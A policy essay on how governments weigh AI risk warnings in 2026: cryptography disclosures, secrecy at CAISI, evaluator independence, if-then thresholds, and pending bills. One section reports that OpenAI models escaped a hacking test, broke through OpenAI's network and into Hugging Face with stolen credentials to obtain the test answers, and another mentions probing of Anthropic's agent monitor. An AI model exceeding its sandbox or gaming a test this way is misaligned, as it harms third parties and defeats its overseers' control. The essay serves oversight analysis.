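VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

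The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google had almost stopped in November (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*), but VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused.

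Two public warnings issued on the same day seemed to conflict. The NSA's own notice described "a significant threat", while a statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The longer extract in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) suggests that they could both be true, because the NSA was describing the AI discoveries together with the older worry about quantum computers, and it gave no date. Each reader can also assign their own odds to "significant", as with the "serious possibility" that embarrassed Sherman Kent in 1951.

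People guessed at what the disclosure left out. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and describes online fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing and could not share all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common families of encryption, was affected. His post was more specific than the official warnings, and readers could not tell whether it reflected the briefing or ordinary caution.

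On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

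An official could learn most from the companies' own actions. The companies had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, and now intended to finish in the first half of 2027. This takes money and staff time, so it is better evidence of urgency than strong wording. Hospitals and ministries can also compare the date with their own plans.

The statement was still too vague for some decisions. Suppose a health service must keep its records secret for ten years, and spies who are recording its traffic will be able to decrypt it in five. Everything the service sends before it changes its encryption is at risk. If decryption is 20 years away, the same records are safe. An official without even a rough estimate can't tell which messages are too sensitive to send in the meantime.

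### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because it has survived years of open attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In her view, slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

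The argument is strong if adversaries would soon find the weakness anyway. Suppose banks need 18 months to change their encryption, and a hostile state would find the weakness by itself in two years. If an American company finds it now and warns the banks, they finish six months before the state would have found it. Even if the state steals the finding on the first day, it has 18 months to exploit it. If the company had never looked, the state would have had at least that long, and longer if it kept its discovery secret.

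But if the state would have needed ten years, the banks might have moved to post-quantum encryption by then for other reasons. In that case, finding the weakness early would mostly have created something to steal. Outsiders can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth, because the companies have not disclosed how hard the discovery was.

The argument is also weaker after the first warning. Banks can start changing their encryption as soon as they know that a weakness exists. Developing the weakness into a working attack would help them much less, and would give a thief something more valuable than the warning. A narrow pause on that final step could therefore make sense even if Goldwasser is right about research in general. Work on the new standards should continue, because everyone is about to depend on them.

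By 6 December the NSA was considering much broader rules, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). Under these rules, researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI might need security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users of AI would be less able to look for weaknesses. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) includes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

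A first look would also give the NSA a conflict of interest, since the agency could exploit a weakness against foreign targets for as long as nobody fixed it. In this case it instead urged everyone running national security systems to change their encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. That counts in its favour, but an official would have more reason to trust the arrangement if it included a deadline for warning the public.

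### A testing centre that stopped publishing

CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the American government and used to publish the results. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Within days of the order, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments, according to Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

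The security case for classifying the benchmark is reasonable. Hickok, who heads a research group on AI policy, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secret questions are also harder for developers to train their models on, so the scores may better reflect what the models can do.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions than for the conclusions. A hospital's security manager does not need to see the questions, but would benefit from knowing that a model on sale next month can break into small networks. Hickok points out that even many security professionals who protect essential services will not learn the results. The order also does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO a role. Hickok adds that foreign governments are unlikely to trust the NSA to certify AI for them.

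Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 30 June, and his office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement, but argued that through its public work CAISI helped American researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would still let the government withhold real secrets.

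In an August letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Democratic representative Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt. He was also concerned that CAISI no longer published findings on how far Chinese models repeat propaganda. Under the administration's own 2025 AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish the results where appropriate. Such findings are hard to describe as an information hazard, so the security argument does little to explain their absence.

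The one notable exception was the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published in July. Having a British partner may have made publication easier, and there was less reason for secrecy because anyone would soon be able to download the model. Publication also suited the US government, which wanted to show that American models were ahead. If a government publishes tests only of its rivals' models, outsiders can't use them to judge the danger from its own models.

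Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the government's framework for reviewing models and sued to obtain it. In September the group received 132 pages, almost all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

By November the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials there could alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of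 its British counterpart's.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would probably not know if it had. People notice a missing report when a centre publishes regularly, and scientists can compare its results with someone else's. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a model is safe, too dangerous to discuss, or untested.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

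Companies have the opposite temptation, because a frightening result can help sell a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The charge of hype is understandable, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for the public is also telling customers and investors that it is extraordinarily capable. Most outside experts could not try the model, which made the claim harder to check.

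Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI's network tests also suggest a gain in attack ability. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic was therefore right about an important part of its claim, whatever its motives, but the evidence did not support every dramatic account of the model.

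Epoch AI's distinction matters to an official defending hospitals. If AI mainly helps attackers exploit flaws that are already public, installing updates faster is a good response. If it also finds many new flaws, there will be no update to install at first, and hospitals will need ways to limit the damage after a break-in.

Commercial motives can favour reassurance as well as alarm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that it would soon release the model broadly but limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers. The announcement could suggest to investors that the product was powerful and to governments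 that the company was careful.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell defences against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. That is a reason to look for evidence from someone without that interest, but it doesn't make the warning false.

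### One result, opposite readings

Better evidence may not end these arguments. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1, compares test results to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Most results have the form "the model did x under conditions y". People who already worry about x see proof that the model can do it, while sceptics point to y and say the testers set up the conditions to produce x.

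Mythos Preview completed attacks on AISI's test network, which had no defenders. A worried official can point to the completed attacks, and a sceptical one to the lack of defenders. Both are right, so repeating the same test would not settle much. Repeating it with defenders would help settle the disagreement, because the two officials should expect different results.

Leicht thinks both readings can be too simple. A model may have a dangerous ability just because it has improved at everything, and the danger then depends on whether people can access that ability. But the fact that someone prompted the model is also a weak excuse, because criminals can prompt it too. Leicht recommends that researchers who test for misuse explain how much harm the model's help would add, much as they would in a risk model.

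Evaluators gain little publicity by measuring how often a model does something frightening, because a headline that it "could" do so attracts almost as much attention if it happened in 1% of attempts as in 50%. Developers can then feature the striking results in their reports. Leicht also warns about the evaluators' own interests, since some of them share funders with the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can easily use this against them.

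The same essay describes a dilemma for anyone who publicises such results. If the results show a serious present danger, evaluators should openly ask companies to stop the release. If the results only show where the technology is heading, dramatic language will make people discount later warnings. Leicht proposes that evaluators end each evaluation with a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and state whether it concerns this model or future ones.

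This would also let people check afterwards who was right. Evaluators may resist making recommendations, because these depend on how much risk a society should accept as well as on measurements. Leicht suggests that a separate body make the recommendation, which seems better because an official could then dispute the advice without disputing the test.

### Comparing the messengers

No messenger has full access, complete independence and freedom to publish:

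| Messenger | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased models | Sells the model | Chooses most of what to publish, though some laws require reports |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, if developers agree | No sales to protect, but depends on the government for money and leadership | Ministers may stop it |
| Contracted evaluator | Usually a test version, often briefly | The developer invites it and may pay it | The contract may limit it |
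| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, staff and documents | The developer chooses it and agrees its terms | Publishes its own reports, after redactions |
| Legislative auditor, such as GAO | Products on sale, in its 2026 test | Answers to the legislature | Publishes, with dangerous details removed |
| Academic | Mostly public models | Varies with funding and reliance on company access | Usually free, but slow |

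The people with the most access tend to depend most on the developer. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading companies largely control who tests their models, what they test, who pays and what becomes public. All four authors belong to a foundation that promotes independent evaluation, so they also have a stake in the subject. They consider paying evaluators from a shared fund, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they judge.

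Official recognition could help a minister choose among evaluators. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets organisations earn a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. But the law does not require developers to hire a designated organisation, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to.

### The terms for embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trials. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that an outsider testing the public model could not have found.

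The next trial was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In the autumn both companies announced longer arrangements:

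| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

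Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* and compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination. Anthropic's other evaluators also get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involve more organisations, which makes it less likely that one friendly assessor will overlook a problem. But a delay could mean a finding about a model arrives after its successor is on sale.

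Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not criticism, and the assessor would state whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board, and particularly serious ones would eventually go to a government body. The last step matters most to officials, because an assessor who finds something too dangerous to publish would otherwise have nobody outside the company to tell.

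Charnock and colleagues focus on companies' internal use of AI, including whether staff would notice an agent evading its restrictions. An official who wants to know whether a model helps novices make a virus still needs an uplift study. Embedded assessors could make that study more credible by confirming that the company had reported all its trials.

### Redacted summaries, cleared briefings and joint statements

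A redacted summary can leave out the method and still work if it gives officials the danger, its likely size, the confidence behind that estimate and the recommended action. It should also explain in general terms what is missing and when its authors will reconsider the omissions. The 132 pages that Protect Democracy received show that redaction can remove everything useful, so someone outside the agency needs to compare the summary with the original. GAO would be a natural choice in the United States.

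The December warning could have been much clearer without helping an attacker. The agencies might have written, for instance, that they saw less than a 1% chance of an attack within a year but at least a 20% chance within five. I invented those figures, but a statement like that would have made clear how the NSA could call the threat "significant" when it wasn't immediate. A finance minister could also have used it to judge whether the money could wait for the next budget.

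Classified briefings let legislators ask about the details. Members of Congress can hear classified information because of their office, but the aides who do much of their reading need clearances. Members also can't discuss what they hear with outside experts, so they depend on whoever gives the briefing. A useful session would therefore include a second specialist who has full access and had no role in producing the finding.

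A secret briefing can also lead to a misleading public account, as the conflicting versions of Mythos's test on classified systems suggest. An agency could reduce this risk by ending each briefing with a few unclassified sentences that members may repeat. Members would then have something accurate to tell voters, and reporters could compare their accounts.

Joint statements help when officials distrust one of the messengers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that in December American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies all urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. The companies included Apple and Oracle as well as the AI developers. An official who suspected Anthropic of advertising could see that organisations with different interests recommended the same step.

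However, many signatures can rest on the same evidence. If all the signatories heard the same briefing, they could all repeat the same mistake. The two discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI are better corroboration because their researchers worked separately. A joint statement should make clear which signatories tested the claim themselves and which only support the remedy.

Groups also tend to agree on wording that leaves out what they disagree about. In June, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies told company boards to make sure their defences would work during a real incident, but did not mention any AI company. That is sound advice for a board, but it doesn't help a minister decide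 which model to ask about.

The Kimi K3 assessment is a better example because two government institutes tested a named model and published their results along with the limits of the test. Working with a foreign institute also offers some protection against political pressure, since one government may still be free to publish if the other stops.

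## Agreed triggers and what governments did in 2026

A minister who trusts a test result still has to decide whether it is serious enough to act on. That decision is harder to make after the result arrives, because a company is waiting to sell the model and anyone who dislikes the obvious response can find a flaw in the test. Officials can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand what they will do if a result crosses a set threshold. American officials had few such agreements in 2026, so their actions that year show how they respond to warnings without them.

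### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding where the line should be. A precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, and doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when:

p > C / L

A hypothetical health ministry could spend $40 million this year securing the networks of small hospitals to prevent a wave of attacks that would cost $800 million, so its cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 5%. The ministry puts the chance of such a wave at 3%, which makes the expected loss $24 million, so it doesn't spend the money. Then evaluators report that a model anyone can download can break into networks like these, and the ministry's advisers raise their estimate to 8%. The expected loss is now $64 million, so the ministry should spend the money.

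The ministry doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 8% or 30%, because it would do the same thing either way. More research is worth paying for only if it could move the estimate across the 5% threshold. This makes the rule useful for AI risks, where honest estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the total loss. If the repairs would stop only half of the damage, L falls to $400 million, the line rises to 10%, and an 8% chance no longer justifies the spending. An evaluator who wants officials to act therefore has to explain both how capable the model is and how well the precaution works.

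The rule treats an $800 million loss as exactly 20 times as bad as a $40 million bill, but a country might never recover from the worst disasters and could reasonably pay extra to avoid them. It also assumes that officials must decide now. If a decisive test will finish in three weeks, waiting may be cheaper, unless the developer is about to release the model's weights.

The cost of a precaution and the loss it is meant to prevent also tend to fall on different people. A developer that paid the full $40 million but would bear only a tenth of the $800 million loss would not find the precaution worthwhile until the probability of the loss passed 50%. This is a good reason not to let developers alone set the thresholds, although they set most of the early ones.

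### If-then commitments

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), who directs policy at METR, says a company making such commitments should first ask which abilities it would be unprepared to handle in its next model. It then writes down what it will do if a test finds one. For instance, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company must have strong assurance that the model will refuse to help and that nobody can steal its weights. If those protections aren't ready, the company stops developing more capable models until they are. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to write policies like this.

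These policies appeal mainly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same one. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away expects the "if" never to happen, so they lose nothing by agreeing. Painter has also seen companies with these policies give their security teams more staff and money, because managers realise that weak security could one day delay a product. This is plausible, though it is one adviser's experience of working with companies.

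A trigger worded as "can guide a novice" is hard to apply to test results. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks, but the AI group did better at most of the individual steps. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a model meets the trigger. Companies could settle this in advance by stating how large an effect counts and how sure they need to be, but Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 of the frameworks they scored were weak at defining acceptable risk.

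Models are also becoming too capable for the tests. A company usually shows that its model is below a threshold by giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. METR spent months building research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and found that models already did about as well as people do in their first two hours. Painter expects it will become hard to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable, and suggests that some triggers could be based on incident reports or patterns of use instead. These are easier to observe, but relying on them loses much of the benefit of acting before any harm occurs.

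A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Some early policies had a threshold for models that could spread across the internet and fund themselves through fraud. Painter later came to think that automated AI research mattered more. That change of view seems reasonable, but a company could also revise a threshold because its next model is about to cross it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was behind a revision. One solution would be to apply each revision only to models whose training starts after it.

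The original proposal also allowed a developer to carry on past its own threshold if it believed that rival models had already made the risk intolerable and that stopping would only make things worse. The developer would then have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention and tell the public why the risk was so high, but the proposal didn't oblige any official to respond. Painter acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out exactly what companies would owe the public in that situation.

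### What became of 211 adverse findings

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the 2025 criticism of evidence-based AI policy, and three colleagues studied how often anyone acts on evaluators' findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Casper and colleagues extracted 1,120 distinct findings and classed 211 as adverse, meaning each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and indicated a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

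| | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings | 211 | |
| Policy uptake documented | 40 | 19% |
| Binding action | 1 | 0.5% |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 | |
| Specific and proportionate company response documented | 25 | 14% |

A company response counted only if the company had published a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policy uptake was defined more loosely, as any documented policy response, binding or not. In 39 of the 40 cases, the response was not legally binding.

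This method misses everything that companies and officials do privately. An evaluator may tell a developer about a flaw before release, and the developer may fix it without mentioning the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 significant findings that got no public response, the true response rate would be 57% rather than 14%. Security agencies also have reason to hide what they do. A minister may act on several reports without citing any.

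The count of binding actions is probably more reliable, since a government can't easily force a company to do something without the company knowing. Secret orders are possible, but it would take many to change the overall conclusion.

Even a perfect count would not show how many of the 211 findings deserved action. Under the cost-loss rule, officials should not act on a real hazard if the only available remedy costs more than the harm it would prevent. Several findings may also concern the same weakness, which one new rule could address. The study is therefore better evidence that responses are hard to trace than that officials were negligent. Casper and colleagues accordingly recommend that AI have formal procedures for demanding a response and checking that it worked, similar to those used by oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

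### A hacking model, an order and a withdrawal

The events of 2026 allow a closer look at what moves officials:

| Date | Step | Did it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | No, Anthropic's own choice |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | No |
| 4 June | House draft of a broad AI law | No |
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models | Yes |
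| 25 June | AI Incident Reporting Act introduced | No |
| 6 July | Illinois's SB 315 signed | Yes, from January 2027 |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the break-in | – |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act introduced | No |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No |
| Early December | Dates for the accord; three regulatory proposals pending | No |

The executive order came within two months of Mythos Preview, and much of it concerns hacking. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services could find software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. It also directed agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better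 access to security tools. The Treasury would be an odd choice to run the clearinghouse unless officials were worried about banks, so its selection is some evidence that the model had alarmed financial officials as well as security agencies.

The committee's summary cites an April World Economic Forum article about Mythos to explain the danger. Together with the timing and content of the order, this is fairly good evidence that proof of a capability led the government to act before any comparable accident had become public. But congressional Republicans wrote the summary, so it may not reflect the reasons of the White House, which wrote the order. It is also hard to separate the effect of AISI's test results from the effects of Anthropic's dramatic decision to withhold the model and the briefings and demonstrations that members of Congress and their staff received that April.

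Politics seems to have determined how far the order went. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or approval before release. The classified benchmark sets the threshold for which models count as "covered", but what follows is voluntary. The developer may discuss the classification with the government, give it early access and help choose "trusted partners" who can use the model before others. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess who qualifies.

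Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare, which described these events in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

A demonstration may have prompted the withdrawal, since Senator Mark Warner gave the disputed account of Mythos breaking into classified systems the day before. But Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, and that release alone could explain why the department acted that week. The dates fit both explanations, so the evidence that the demonstration was decisive is weak.

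The withdrawal shows what can happen without an agreed trigger. An order had just ruled out mandatory approval, but within days Anthropic lost two products for 19 days. An outsider can't apply the cost-loss rule to this decision without knowing how likely the department thought harm was and how much harm it expected the withdrawal to prevent. If the government had set a threshold in May, Anthropic could have tested its models against it before launch.

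### The escape into Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a hacking test. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests to measure their full ability.

*Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes what the models did next, none of which they had been told to do. The test environment had no internet access, so they looked for unknown software flaws and used them to move through OpenAI's network until they reached a computer that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and test materials, held the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws.

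The models obtained some internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials, repaired the flaws and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The direct damage was small, but real companies' defences failed, which a test on a simulated network cannot show.

It also exposed a weakness in any rule that depends on incidents. Hugging Face described the intrusion publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI apparently learned only then, about a week after the event, that its own models had escaped. A law that requires developers to report a loss of control is of little use until they know it has happened. CNAS relays a warning from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those confined to their own systems. Officials who wait for incidents will therefore see an incomplete sample.

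The June order would not have applied to the unreleased model either, because its framework doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. CNAS recommended extending the order to powerful internal models and making incident reports compulsory.

### Bills that were already written

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* is therefore wrong to call the escape the bill's "trigger", though the incident did give the sponsors a vivid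 example and a receptive audience.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, has a similar history. It would require model reports, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* traces its core to the broad draft law that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published seven weeks earlier. That draft defined acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, so its sponsors had at least recognised the gap in companies' frameworks. Moran's incident-reporting bill also predates the escape, by about two weeks.

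In all three cases, strong documentary evidence rules out the July incident as the reason for writing the bill, though the incident may well have affected what happened to the bills afterwards. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the attack could be the first of a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) published an article in which he said further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year. Sponsors have an obvious reason to connect their bills to the news, so these remarks are better evidence of how they wanted to persuade colleagues than of what had persuaded them.

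The Kill Switch Act would apply the if-then idea to incidents. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as a loss of control. A test showing that a model could help a novice make a virus apparently would not be grounds for an order, because no incident would have occurred.

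A House bill would allow developers to be fined up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Fines can't make the bill work for copies of a model whose weights other people have downloaded, because the developer can't switch those copies off.

### An inquiry, an accord and an election

The first official reactions to the incident were mild. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. In response to the incident, Republican Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about plans for a subcommittee investigation and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the letter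 in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* but judged that a safety law before the November election might be a remote prospect.

Congressional committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By then, supporters of stricter rules were relying heavily on incidents and insiders' statements. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts demanded binding standards (ARI, 2026). They asked for compulsory independent evaluations but did not cite any capability evaluation results as a reason. Three days earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to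 Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had pointed to developers losing control of AI agents and to warnings from experts and executives. The senator also recalled hearing about the threat to humanity "for years", so the warnings alone had evidently not been enough to produce a bill like the one Schiff would introduce in December.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls and independent audits. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would keep relying on self-regulation. President Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and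 Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, all by 31 December. By 31 January, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Deadlines are easier to check than vague thresholds, but none of these commitments specifies what a company must do if the auditor finds something dangerous.

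The causes of the accord are harder to establish. It came ten weeks after the incident and includes controls that the incident had shown to be necessary. It also suited the White House, which faced an election within six weeks and disliked strict rules of the kind Congress was drafting. The incident probably made some response necessary, and the response was probably voluntary for political reasons, but the only evidence for this is the timing and the administration's known preferences.

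*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a rush of proposals in the weeks before the election, as Democratic members tried to establish their own version of AI policy before their party took control. By then, AI regulation had supporters in both parties. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

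### The three proposals pending in December

By 4 December Congress had three substantial proposals for regulating the most advanced models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
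|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standards and release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Support from both parties | Not formally | No | Yes, one Republican |

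The proposals differ most in what happens if an official does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until someone approved it, so a regulator who ignored a worrying result would delay the product. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but could apparently choose to let it go ahead if it met the standards. Giving officials the power to act solves only half of the problem that the Belfer study describes. But requiring approval also delays harmless models, and under the cost-loss rule that delay would be part of C.

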